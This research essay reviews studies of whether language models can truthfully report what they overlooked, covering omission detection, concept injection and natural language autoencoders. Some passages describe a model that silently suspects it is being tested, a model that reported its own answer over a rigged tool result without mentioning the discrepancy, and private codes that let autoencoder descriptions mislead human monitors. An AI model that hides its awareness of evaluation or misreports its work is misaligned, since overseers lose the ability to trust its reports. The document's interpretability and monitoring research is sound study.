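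They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that were really missing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that listed the entire poem would find every missing line, but nine in ten of its entries would be wrong, giving it an F1 of about 18%. A simple program could do the whole task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%, both with extended reasoning. On the code changes, no model exceeded 40%.

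The difficulty was specific to deletions. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three models found them with an F1 of nearly 99.5%. On the deletion task with poems, the same three scored between 30.2% and 73.5%.

Fu and colleagues propose that the cause lies in how attention works. A head finds information by matching its query against keys, and a deleted line has no key. To test this, they marked each gap with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" or a row of ten underscores:

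| Model | Gaps unmarked | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |

The improvement fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A placeholder gives attention something to match, but it also shows where each gap is, which would help under almost any explanation.

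Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because a long deleted stretch lets a model recite several lines in a row, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. One overlooked line in a long note would be among the harder cases. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer scores don't seem to have been published. Today's leading models may do much better, particularly if they compare the two texts line by line before answering.

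The same problem could affect looking back. If the warfarin left no trace where the verdict formed, an attention head has nothing to match at that position. The model would have to detect the failed match, even though the head must still put its attention weight somewhere, often on an attention sink. This is only an inference from the hypothesis, but it suggests that "I used the warfarin" may be easier for a model to ground than "I did not use the warfarin".

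### Missing facts in clinical notes

AbsenceBench gives the model both versions of a text. A doctor's question is harder to answer because the model has no complete version of the approval to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the doctor's. Hospitals increasingly use AI to write consultation notes, and some developers use a second model, the judge, to check the notes against the transcript. The researchers gave judges pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 pairs, one note contained something added or altered.

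They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half:

discrimination = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(tie)

Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where guessing would give 0.5 on either. A judge that the researchers' company uses in its products scored 0.89 on added or altered content and 0.52 on omissions. Two of the eight versions, run on a model from another family, showed the same gap.

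Telling the judges to check for completeness, changing the answer format and collecting several votes made little practical difference. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking each one against the note did help. One system built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure, with more room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The best of the original scoring judges flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Most omissions still went unnoticed, especially when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

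*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance outside medicine. The researchers took lists of acceptable answers to questions about word meanings, added two wrong entries or removed two right ones, and had models review the lists. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the wrong additions and restored 10% of the missing entries. The larger Qwen2.5-72B caught 86% and restored 38%, but it also proposed an average of more than five unnecessary additions to each list that was already complete. It may therefore have restored more missing entries partly because it suggested more additions overall.

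In these studies, models check text they did not write, so the results measure how well rereading works and provide no evidence about looking back. They do suggest that "Did you miss anything?" is a poor question for the doctor to ask, because the model has to find the gap by itself. "Did you take the warfarin into account?" names a specific fact to check. But a model that apologises for anything the doctor names would apologise for the warfarin whether or not it had missed it. To test for this, the doctor could ask the same question about every fact in the note, including facts that the approval plainly relied on, and see whether the model apologises for those too.

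## Does the report change when the internal state changes?

If the model apologises for overlooking some facts in the note but not others, the doctor still can't tell whether its answers depend on what happened inside it or on how each fact reads. Testing this requires changing the internal state, keeping the text the same and asking again. Researchers have done this many times with concept injection, which adds a concept to a model's activations. Their results apply only partly here, because a statement of neglect is about something the model left out.

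### How concept injection works

Lindsey starts by making a vector for a concept. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and saves its activation at one layer, just before it replies. Subtracting the average activation for the same request about other words gives a vector v that represents bread.

In the test itself, the prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey adds the vector to the chosen layer from just before the trial begins until the reply ends:

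h′ = h + αv

Here h is the ordinary activation and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same on every trial, so the model could detect whether there was an injection only from its activations.

A second model graded a reply as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

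Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, with an injection strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models released to users claimed to detect one. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

The model still didn't report most injections. Sometimes it denied noticing anything while the vector was visibly shaping its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also left out the explanation, as a doctor would, and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the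 concept.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for saying yes

The two measures from the inattentional blindness experiments, sensitivity (d′) and the criterion for saying yes (c), can show whether a model reports few injections because it barely detects them or because it requires a lot of evidence. A rough calculation for Opus 4.1 takes the hit rate as 0.20. A false-alarm rate of exactly zero on clean trials, those without an injection, would make the sensitivity infinite, so the usual correction counts 0 out of 100 as 0.5 out of 101:

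d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.005) ≈ 1.7

c = −½ [z(0.20) + z(0.005)] ≈ 1.7

The criterion c is very high. If the model kept the same sensitivity but favoured neither answer, it would report about 81% of injections and raise a false alarm on about 19% of clean trials. These figures are rough. Zero false alarms in 100 clean trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, which would lower d′ to about 1.0. Lindsey's 20% also leaves out replies that detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and counting them would raise d′.

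Several findings suggest that models have more evidence than their answers show. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They then removed a direction in the activations linked to refusing requests, on the theory that models learn to deny having thoughts while learning to refuse. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

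Most of that gain could come from a lower threshold for saying yes. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8. If the original false-alarm rate was 0.1%, the original d′ was also about 1.8, and only the threshold changed. If the rate was 0.5%, the original d′ was about 1.3, so d′ did improve.

Another of their results is harder to explain by a lower threshold. They trained a single bias vector, which the model adds to its activations on every trial. This increased detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms. With a d′ of 1.8, reaching even 75% detection by lowering the threshold would raise the false alarm rate to about 13%. And because the vector is the same on every trial, it carries no information about which trials contain an injection, so that information must already have been in the network.

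The prompt alone can have a comparable effect. In experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier activations. They then added a document to the prompt arguing that introspection in AI is possible, which their conference abstract describes as accurate information about how it works. The rate at which the model detected injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also became better at naming the concept. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61, whereas perfect answers would carry about 3.2 bits.

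Even without the document, the model's middle layers carried a signal for "yes", but the last layers weakened it before it reached the answer. So a model may report that it noticed nothing because of how the request was worded.

### A default answer that evidence can overturn

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma3-27B detects an injection. They analyzed the network's features, which are learned patterns of activity. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to an injected vector and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates.

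The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite direction. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% for concepts that the model usually missed. This result answers the objection that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes a model say yes. If only one such direction mattered, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection.

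The circuit gives a default answer until evidence overturns it. A grounded apology could work the same way, but nobody has found a circuit that checks for traces of a fact such as the warfarin. The circuit in Gemma also depends on how the model was trained. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not anything had been injected.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) uses a task that is less affected by a model's tendency to say yes. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing, and the model must answer with the altered word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use anything it has already written.

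| Model | Correct word named after an injection | "None" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. Results varied widely around the averages. For instance, when the labels were digits in shuffled order, LLaMA answered "none" on only 13% of the trials where that was correct. The researchers also kept the concepts that worked best in a trial run, so the figures in the middle column are higher than they would be for ordinary words.

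Two small groups of attention heads account for much of this behaviour. About 32 gate heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two router heads in a later layer affect which word it names. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in about 38 to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%.

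The researchers could redirect a report without changing the text, which is strong evidence that the reports depend on the altered activations. Their results also suggest why some states are harder to report than others. When the models located a concept well, the gate heads' queries and attention weights were better aligned with the changes it produced in the heads' inputs. Those changes were not much larger than the ones produced by concepts the models located badly. A model might therefore be able to report that it neglected the warfarin but not that it neglected the patient's kidney function, even if both omissions were equally complete.

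### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

The model's answer is useful to the doctor only if it identifies the right fact. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald tested whether two of the largest open models could detect and name concepts injected into their internal states, using 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7% and named 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm in its 30 to 50 control trials.

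When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was. Far fewer names were correct when the researchers stopped injecting before the reply began, so even the correct names may come from the injection pushing the model towards a word.

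Giving the model the answer, by having it say "Bread" in the conversation before the question, improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. A doctor who asks about warfarin gives the model a similar hint, which makes it easy for the model to name the right drug but helps it less in finding out what happened.

Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one layer where the difference was clearer, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and at the same setting it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still believe that the models detect something, because Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims.

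*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises a related doubt about a smaller Llama model. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, part of the apparent success on yes-or-no questions comes from a general shift towards answering yes, although the effect remains in a harder version of the task with ten sentences. A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, compares the shift with answers to unrelated factual questions and argues that current open models are not introspecting.

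Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether a model can tell a change in its activations from an unusual prompt. They added a third kind of trial, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept. When the only possible answers were that an injection had occurred or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials. They then offered the models a third answer, "the text was manipulated". Llama did about as well as chance and mostly chose the answer about its activations, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

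These results don't show that the models have no access to their own states, and Singh and colleagues say so. When Lindsey injected a concept over a sentence, the Claude models could often keep the two apart, naming the concept when asked what word was on their mind and copying the sentence exactly when asked to do that instead.

Zou and colleagues reject the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. In their view, a report that something inside has changed is introspective if an internal change causes it in the right way. Their definition may be right, but it doesn't help the doctor, because a model that can only detect that something was wrong with its approval has no basis for saying that it overlooked the warfarin.

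Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment more closely related to neglect. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each model's layers supported the two answers, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Success would suggest that a model can detect how much it relied on the evidence.

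But Singh and colleagues trained a probe on only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it did as well as the models or better. Llama 3-70B had predicted which group its support for the remembered answer would fall into with 46% accuracy, and the probe reached 50%. For Gemma 3-27B the figures were 48% and 57%. The models' apparent self-knowledge could therefore be matched without access to the contradictory evidence.

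### When the report does not move at all

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result. Ferrara altered activations in eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether their computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching sham run with the same procedure and questions but no alteration.

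Ferrara measured how well the reports separated altered runs from sham runs using AUROC, which works much like the score that Fox and colleagues gave their judges. AUROC is the probability that an altered run scores higher than a sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs in the two models that Ferrara tested most, the AUROC was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Counting replies in the wrong format as "no change detected" would have put the AUROC slightly below 0.5.

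Both models' activations contained information about whether a run had been altered. Linear probes at the altered layer distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. In later layers, the probes made no errors on the 48 activations that Ferrara held back for testing. Rubin and colleagues found a similar gap between probe results and a model's answers early in its training. To rule out a fault in the method, Ferrara trained a version of the Qwen model to report such changes, and it classified all 200 test runs correctly.

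The threshold explains some of this. On every trial that could be scored, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered its activations. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, a weak signal that was missing from the answer itself but that a more detailed question could reveal.

The kind of change probably matters too. Ferrara's alterations did not correspond to any concept the model could name, and other studies also found that models are bad at reporting such changes. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in only nine of 100 trials, even when Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The models Zou and colleagues studied could not locate random vectors at all. Removing information about warfarin would be a more meaningful change, so Ferrara's result doesn't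 prove that models would fail to report it. But it does show that a change can be easy to read from the activations up to the last layers and still have no effect on what the model says.

In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller reviews a year of injection experiments and repeats many of them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller thinks it is up to those developers to show that their models are different.

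That seems a fair judgement on introspection in general. But a report only has to depend on the state it describes to be grounded, and the experiments with gate and router heads show that some reports of injected vectors do. There is much weaker evidence that models can identify the content of a change, which they would need to do to say what they overlooked.

### Changing the examples instead of the state

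A grounded report should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes but the internal state does not. Konrad's *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* tested this in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Konrad steered each model towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded its answers. Without steering, the model then had to predict what it would say if steered towards a named emotion, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers from a different emotion, such as anger.

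The score compares the words of the prediction with the real answers:

source pull = overlap with the wrong emotion's answer − overlap with the named emotion's answer

The named emotion never changed, so the examples should have made no difference. Without examples, the pull was slightly negative in all three models (between −0.025 and −0.012), so predictions were a little closer to the right answer. With four misleading examples, it rose to 0.030, 0.044 and 0.114. When the prompt had the model correctly identify the emotion the examples came from, the pull fell to about zero.

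The shifts are small. The largest covers only 14% of the distance to a perfect prediction, which would score between about −0.75 and −0.96. The scores without examples are so close to zero that the models could hardly predict their steered answers at all. Nobody was steering the model when it made its prediction, so *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* also tests a model's knowledge of how it would behave, not its access to a current state. The same check would still be useful for the doctor's question, since a model that has already apologised for three oversights in a conversation may apologise for a fourth because of the pattern.

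### A test for statements of neglect

To test a statement of neglect, a researcher would have to remove a fact's influence inside the model. The test needs notes in which the warfarin line normally affects the verdict but the model still approves the ibuprofen. For example, the line might lower the probability of approval from 95% to 70%. The test also needs a control item, which is another fact in the same note with a similar effect on the verdict, such as poor kidney function, which ibuprofen can worsen. Every run uses the same note and the same written approval, which mentions neither fact.

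The researcher suppresses the information about warfarin from the position where the verdict forms until the end of the approval. For example, they could block attention from those positions to the warfarin line and replace the warfarin component of the activations there with its value from a matching note about a harmless drug. They leave the activations at the line itself unchanged so that the model can still read the line when the doctor asks about it.

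The suppression ends before the doctor asks the question. As with swapping the stored keys and values, any difference in the reply must therefore come from what the model stored while it processed the approval.

Before asking anything, the researcher has to check that the suppression worked. The probability of approval should return to about 95%, and probes should find the kidney problem but not the warfarin at the positions where the verdict formed. If the probability stays at 70%, the warfarin is still affecting the verdict by another route, and the correct report is that the model took it into account.

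The test compares four kinds of run. In the sham run, the researcher goes through the whole procedure but changes nothing. Two others suppress the warfarin and the kidney problem respectively. In the last, the researcher removes something unrelated to either fact, adjusted to disturb the model's predictions about as much as the real suppressions do. After each run, the doctor asks whether the model took the warfarin into account and, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether it took the kidney problem into account. The table gives the facts that different kinds of model would say they had overlooked:

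| How the model arrives at its report | Sham | Warfarin suppressed | Kidney problem suppressed | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises for anything, or infers from the text | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Senses only that something is wrong | Neither | Both | Both | Both |
| Grounded report | Neither | Warfarin | Kidney problem | Neither |

The control item is essential because, without it, a model that merely senses a disturbance would look almost the same as one with grounded reports. A single score can summarise the difference. If R_W is the probability that the model says it overlooked the warfarin, and R_K the same for the kidney problem, then:

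specificity = ½ [R_W(warfarin suppressed) − R_W(kidney suppressed)] + ½ [R_K(kidney suppressed) − R_K(warfarin suppressed)]

A model scores 0 for specificity if it apologises for everything or reacts to any disturbance, and 1 if its reports are perfectly grounded. Suppose a model says it overlooked the warfarin in 70% of runs where that is true and in 50% of runs where the researcher suppressed the kidney problem instead. For the kidney problem, the corresponding rates are 60% and 50%. The model's specificity is 0.15, the average of the two differences. Its reports depend somewhat on its internal state, but the doctor should put little trust in any one of them.

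The researcher could also suppress the warfarin gradually, so that its effect on the probability of approval shrinks from 25 points to 12 and then to 3. If the report is grounded, it should become more likely as the effect shrinks. The test is also worth repeating with an explanation of introspection in the prompt, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, and with earlier apologies in the conversation. The explanation might reveal a signal that the model's threshold hides, but the apologies should make no difference.

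Asking "What did you overlook?" without naming a fact would be harder for the model but more informative. When researchers inject a concept, the vector itself makes the model more likely to say the right word. Suppressing the model's representation of the warfarin does not have this effect, and may even make the word less likely. If the model still named the warfarin only when that representation was suppressed, this would be strong evidence that its report depends on its internal state.

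None of the injection studies described here reports a test like this. Ferrara comes closest, with a method that can set part of a network to zero and then ask the model what was removed. But the changes in that study had no known content, so there was no correct answer to score against. Lindsey tried subtracting concept vectors from Opus 4.1's activations instead of adding them. At the right strength, the model detected the subtraction about as often as it detected an ordinary injection, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Subtracting "bread" from a model that isn't processing anything about bread also differs from removing a fact that the model would have used.

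Normandale and colleagues, in their proposal for a 2026 AAAI symposium, suggest a broader experiment in which they would perturb a model's representation of its own attention and observe both what the model prioritises and what it reports. If only the report changed, it would be describing something that had no influence on the model's behaviour. The suppression test applies the same safeguard to a single fact by requiring the approval to change along with the report.

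Even a good score on this test may not carry over to natural neglect, because neglect caused by a researcher may leave different traces from neglect that arises because a line sat in the middle of a long note. Natural neglect and natural use never occur on the same text, so the best available check is to find notes in which the model neglects the warfarin line on its own, restore the line's effect by intervening inside the network, and see whether the model stops apologizing.

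## Does stating the omission change what the model computes next?

After the model has said "I did not take the warfarin into account", the doctor can ask the original question again. If the model now advises against the ibuprofen, the change does not by itself show that the model left out the warfarin the first time, or that it is taking it into account now.

When a model apologizes for overlooking warfarin, its second answer will probably differ from its first even if the apology is false. The model generates the second answer from all the text so far, which now ends with a sentence that mentions warfarin again and implies that the approval was a mistake. A false admission contains the same words as a true one, so it can have much the same effect. The new answer may be better medical advice either way, but it is weak evidence about how the model produced the first one.

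### Controls for the second answer

A researcher could learn more by measuring the probability of approval and varying what comes before the second request. Suppose the note also mentions poor kidney function, and that the model took the kidney problem into account the first time but not the warfarin. The numbers here are invented:

| Before the doctor asks again | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
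| Nothing | 95% |
| The model apologises for overlooking the warfarin | 35% |
| The model apologises for overlooking the kidney problem | 55% |
| A nurse writes that the model overlooked the warfarin | 38% |
| A researcher restores the warfarin's influence inside the network | 70% |

An apology for overlooking the warfarin lowers the probability by 60 points. An apology for overlooking the kidney problem, which the model had already used, lowers it by 40. Any admission of a serious oversight therefore seems to make this model more cautious, and only about 20 of the 60 points seem specific to the warfarin.

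The researcher restores the warfarin's influence directly by patching in activations from a run in which the model used the line. This lowers the probability by 25 points, close to the 20 that the apology seems to account for. That agreement would support the claim that the model had not used the warfarin, since naming a fact it had already used should lower the probability no more than naming the kidney problem did. The subtraction assumes that both apologies make the model equally cautious in general, so several control facts would be better than one.

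However, the nurse's sentence has almost the same effect as the model's own. The test therefore shows how mentioning warfarin affects the answer, but almost nothing about the model's apology. The doctor could name facts one at a time and see whether the answer changes, without asking the model for a report.

Another control is to have the model write that it did take the warfarin into account. A concept can enter the J-space even when someone tells the model not to think about it, so denying the omission might bring the warfarin back into the J-space about as well as admitting it.

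### Turning words back into activations

It would be more informative to translate the statement itself into an activation and compare the result with what the model computed. The research group EleutherAI made an earlier attempt at such a translation, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary, in this case about 50 out of 131,000. A language model read a description of each feature and predicted whether it was active. Because so few features are active, the translation depends heavily on correctly identifying the inactive ones. The model did so for 90% of them, but errors on the other 10% would wrongly switch on about 13,000 features. EleutherAI estimated that the predictions would need to be correct about 99.9% of the time or more.

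A natural language autoencoder does without the dictionary and lets a model describe the activation in its own words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such systems for three Claude models. They work as follows:

1. The target model, which training leaves unchanged, processes a text, and the researchers save one activation, h, from about two thirds of the way through the network.
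2. The verbalizer, a second copy of the model, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h inserted where the vector for a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a third copy that ends at the layer h came from, reads only this description and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

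An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been trained on such an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. They then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. It wrote several descriptions of each activation and received a higher reward when the squared distance between h and ĥ was smaller. A penalty for straying from its initial style kept the descriptions readable.

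They scored the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A system that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

### Checking the descriptions by other means

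A description can score high without being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. In one, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and asked it to write the second. The descriptions suggested that the model planned to end its line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

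That edit contained "mouse", the word the researchers hoped to see, so it might simply have made that word more likely. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd answers more common. Since this edit named neither answer, the result is better evidence that the description had identified something the model used.

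In one case close to neglect, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and was using that instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported the claim that it had worked out the answer in advance. But they also showed the model attending to the tool's result, though less strongly than to its own answer. A statement that it had overlooked the tool's result would therefore probably have been false, because the model seems to have registered the result and given its own answer more weight.

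The most prominent application is detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and counted the response as aware if the description of any token referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten, none of the responses expressed suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives rates of 26% for a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% for real conversations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards awareness raised it, and steering the model away lowered it.

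These checks show that some state inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the checks do not show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that only registered artificial wording would respond to the same changes in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also explain why they didn't ask the model whether it was in a test. A follow-up question lets the model combine clues it had not combined while writing, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so they speculate that it has less room to make new inferences. The doctor's question could also prompt a new inference, because the model may work out the danger of combining the two drugs only when asked about it.

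### Invented details

But the verbalizer is also a language model and can add things that the activation does not contain. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. A description of a passage on Korean history cited a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be right if they recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

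In earlier autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers had hoped it would fall as reconstruction improved, because deleting a true claim from a description increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. In four published autoencoders for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims. Some of those claims may still have been true of the model, since the source text doesn't show what a model was about to write.

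In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in the descriptions with false ones, such as a wrong name. Reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound because the test often missed information known to be in the activation, but the result suggests that most details could be wrong without affecting the score.

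### Could the round trip certify a statement of neglect?

Suppose the model tells the doctor that it overlooked the warfarin, and the verbalizer, given an activation from the original verdict, also describes a decision that didn't take warfarin into account. The verbalizer is a separately trained copy of the model that is never given the doctor's question, so its description is not the model's own report. Like a probe's output, it could at most support the apology's accuracy. The model could still have guessed its apology from the text of the conversation.

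Šekrst and Geld point out that the description has a weakness even as evidence of accuracy, because a description can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation without correctly saying what the activation does. They imagine one that mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, so the claim about the decision could be false without making the reconstruction worse. "The model did not use the warfarin" is also a claim about what happened in the computation, so it could be false in the same way.

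A statement of absence faces a further problem. Lek and colleagues work out the lowest error that even an ideal reconstructor can achieve when every activation has length 1:

lowest average error = 2 − 2 × length of the average activation that fits the description

A verbalizer can give true and informative text about what an activation is not without lowering the lowest possible error. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the average is zero and the lowest possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the lowest possible error remains 2.

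Usually, ruling something out will shift the average a little. Suppose one component of the activation is 1 when it carries the information that the patient takes a blood thinner and 0 when it does not. Among the activations that fit the rest of the description, a share p carry it. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, the best guess for that component is p, and adding a true statement reduces the squared error as follows:

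- "Blood thinner present" reduces it by (1 − p)².
- "Blood thinner absent" reduces it by p².

If p is 10%, the reductions are 0.81 and 0.01, so reporting the drug's presence gives a reduction 81 times as large as reporting its absence. If the description has already established that the patient's medicines include warfarin, p might be 90%, and reporting its absence would then give a reduction of 0.81. Training could therefore reward a true statement that something is missing, but mainly when the rest of the description suggests that it would be present. Even then, the statement would be about what the activation represents, and the model could have represented the warfarin without using it.

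Lek and colleagues developed an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy version of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" then helps because it rules out candidates that the noisy version leaves open. Flow-NLA slowed the growth of invented claims, but Lek and colleagues did not test it on statements of absence.

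Existing verbalizers seem to leave missing things unmentioned. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations in the pattern "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, 80 to 87% of the descriptions included the expected fourth word, such as "queen", and they almost never included the subtracted word. The researchers searched only for the words themselves, so some descriptions may have expressed the subtraction differently. Still, a verbalizer that reads an activation in which the warfarin isn't represented may well describe only the rest of the consultation.

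The lack of any mention in the token descriptions would be ambiguous, because in one of the tests where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, even the descriptions of tokens right next to that remark did not mention the suspicion.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) directly tests whether descriptions reveal that a consideration affected an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Some hints changed the model's answer, while others pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. A separate run without the hint was needed to establish which had happened. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished the two cases moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another (guessing gives 0.5). For Gemma-3-12B, the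 figures were 0.87 and 0.76.

None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint, whether or not it had changed the answer. Inferring from the omission that the model had ignored the hint would have been wrong in every case where the hint changed the answer. The experiment covered only one layer and one position in each model, so a description from another layer or position might have mentioned the hint. The labels also record only whether the answer changed, but a hint that agreed with the model's answer could still have made that answer more probable.

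Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from a description. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "overlooked" for "considered" and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before computing ĥ. The score would not change, but a human reader would believe the opposite of what the description encoded. Dingeto found private codes of this general kind in all five standard training runs of a small artificial system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in the Claude autoencoders, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

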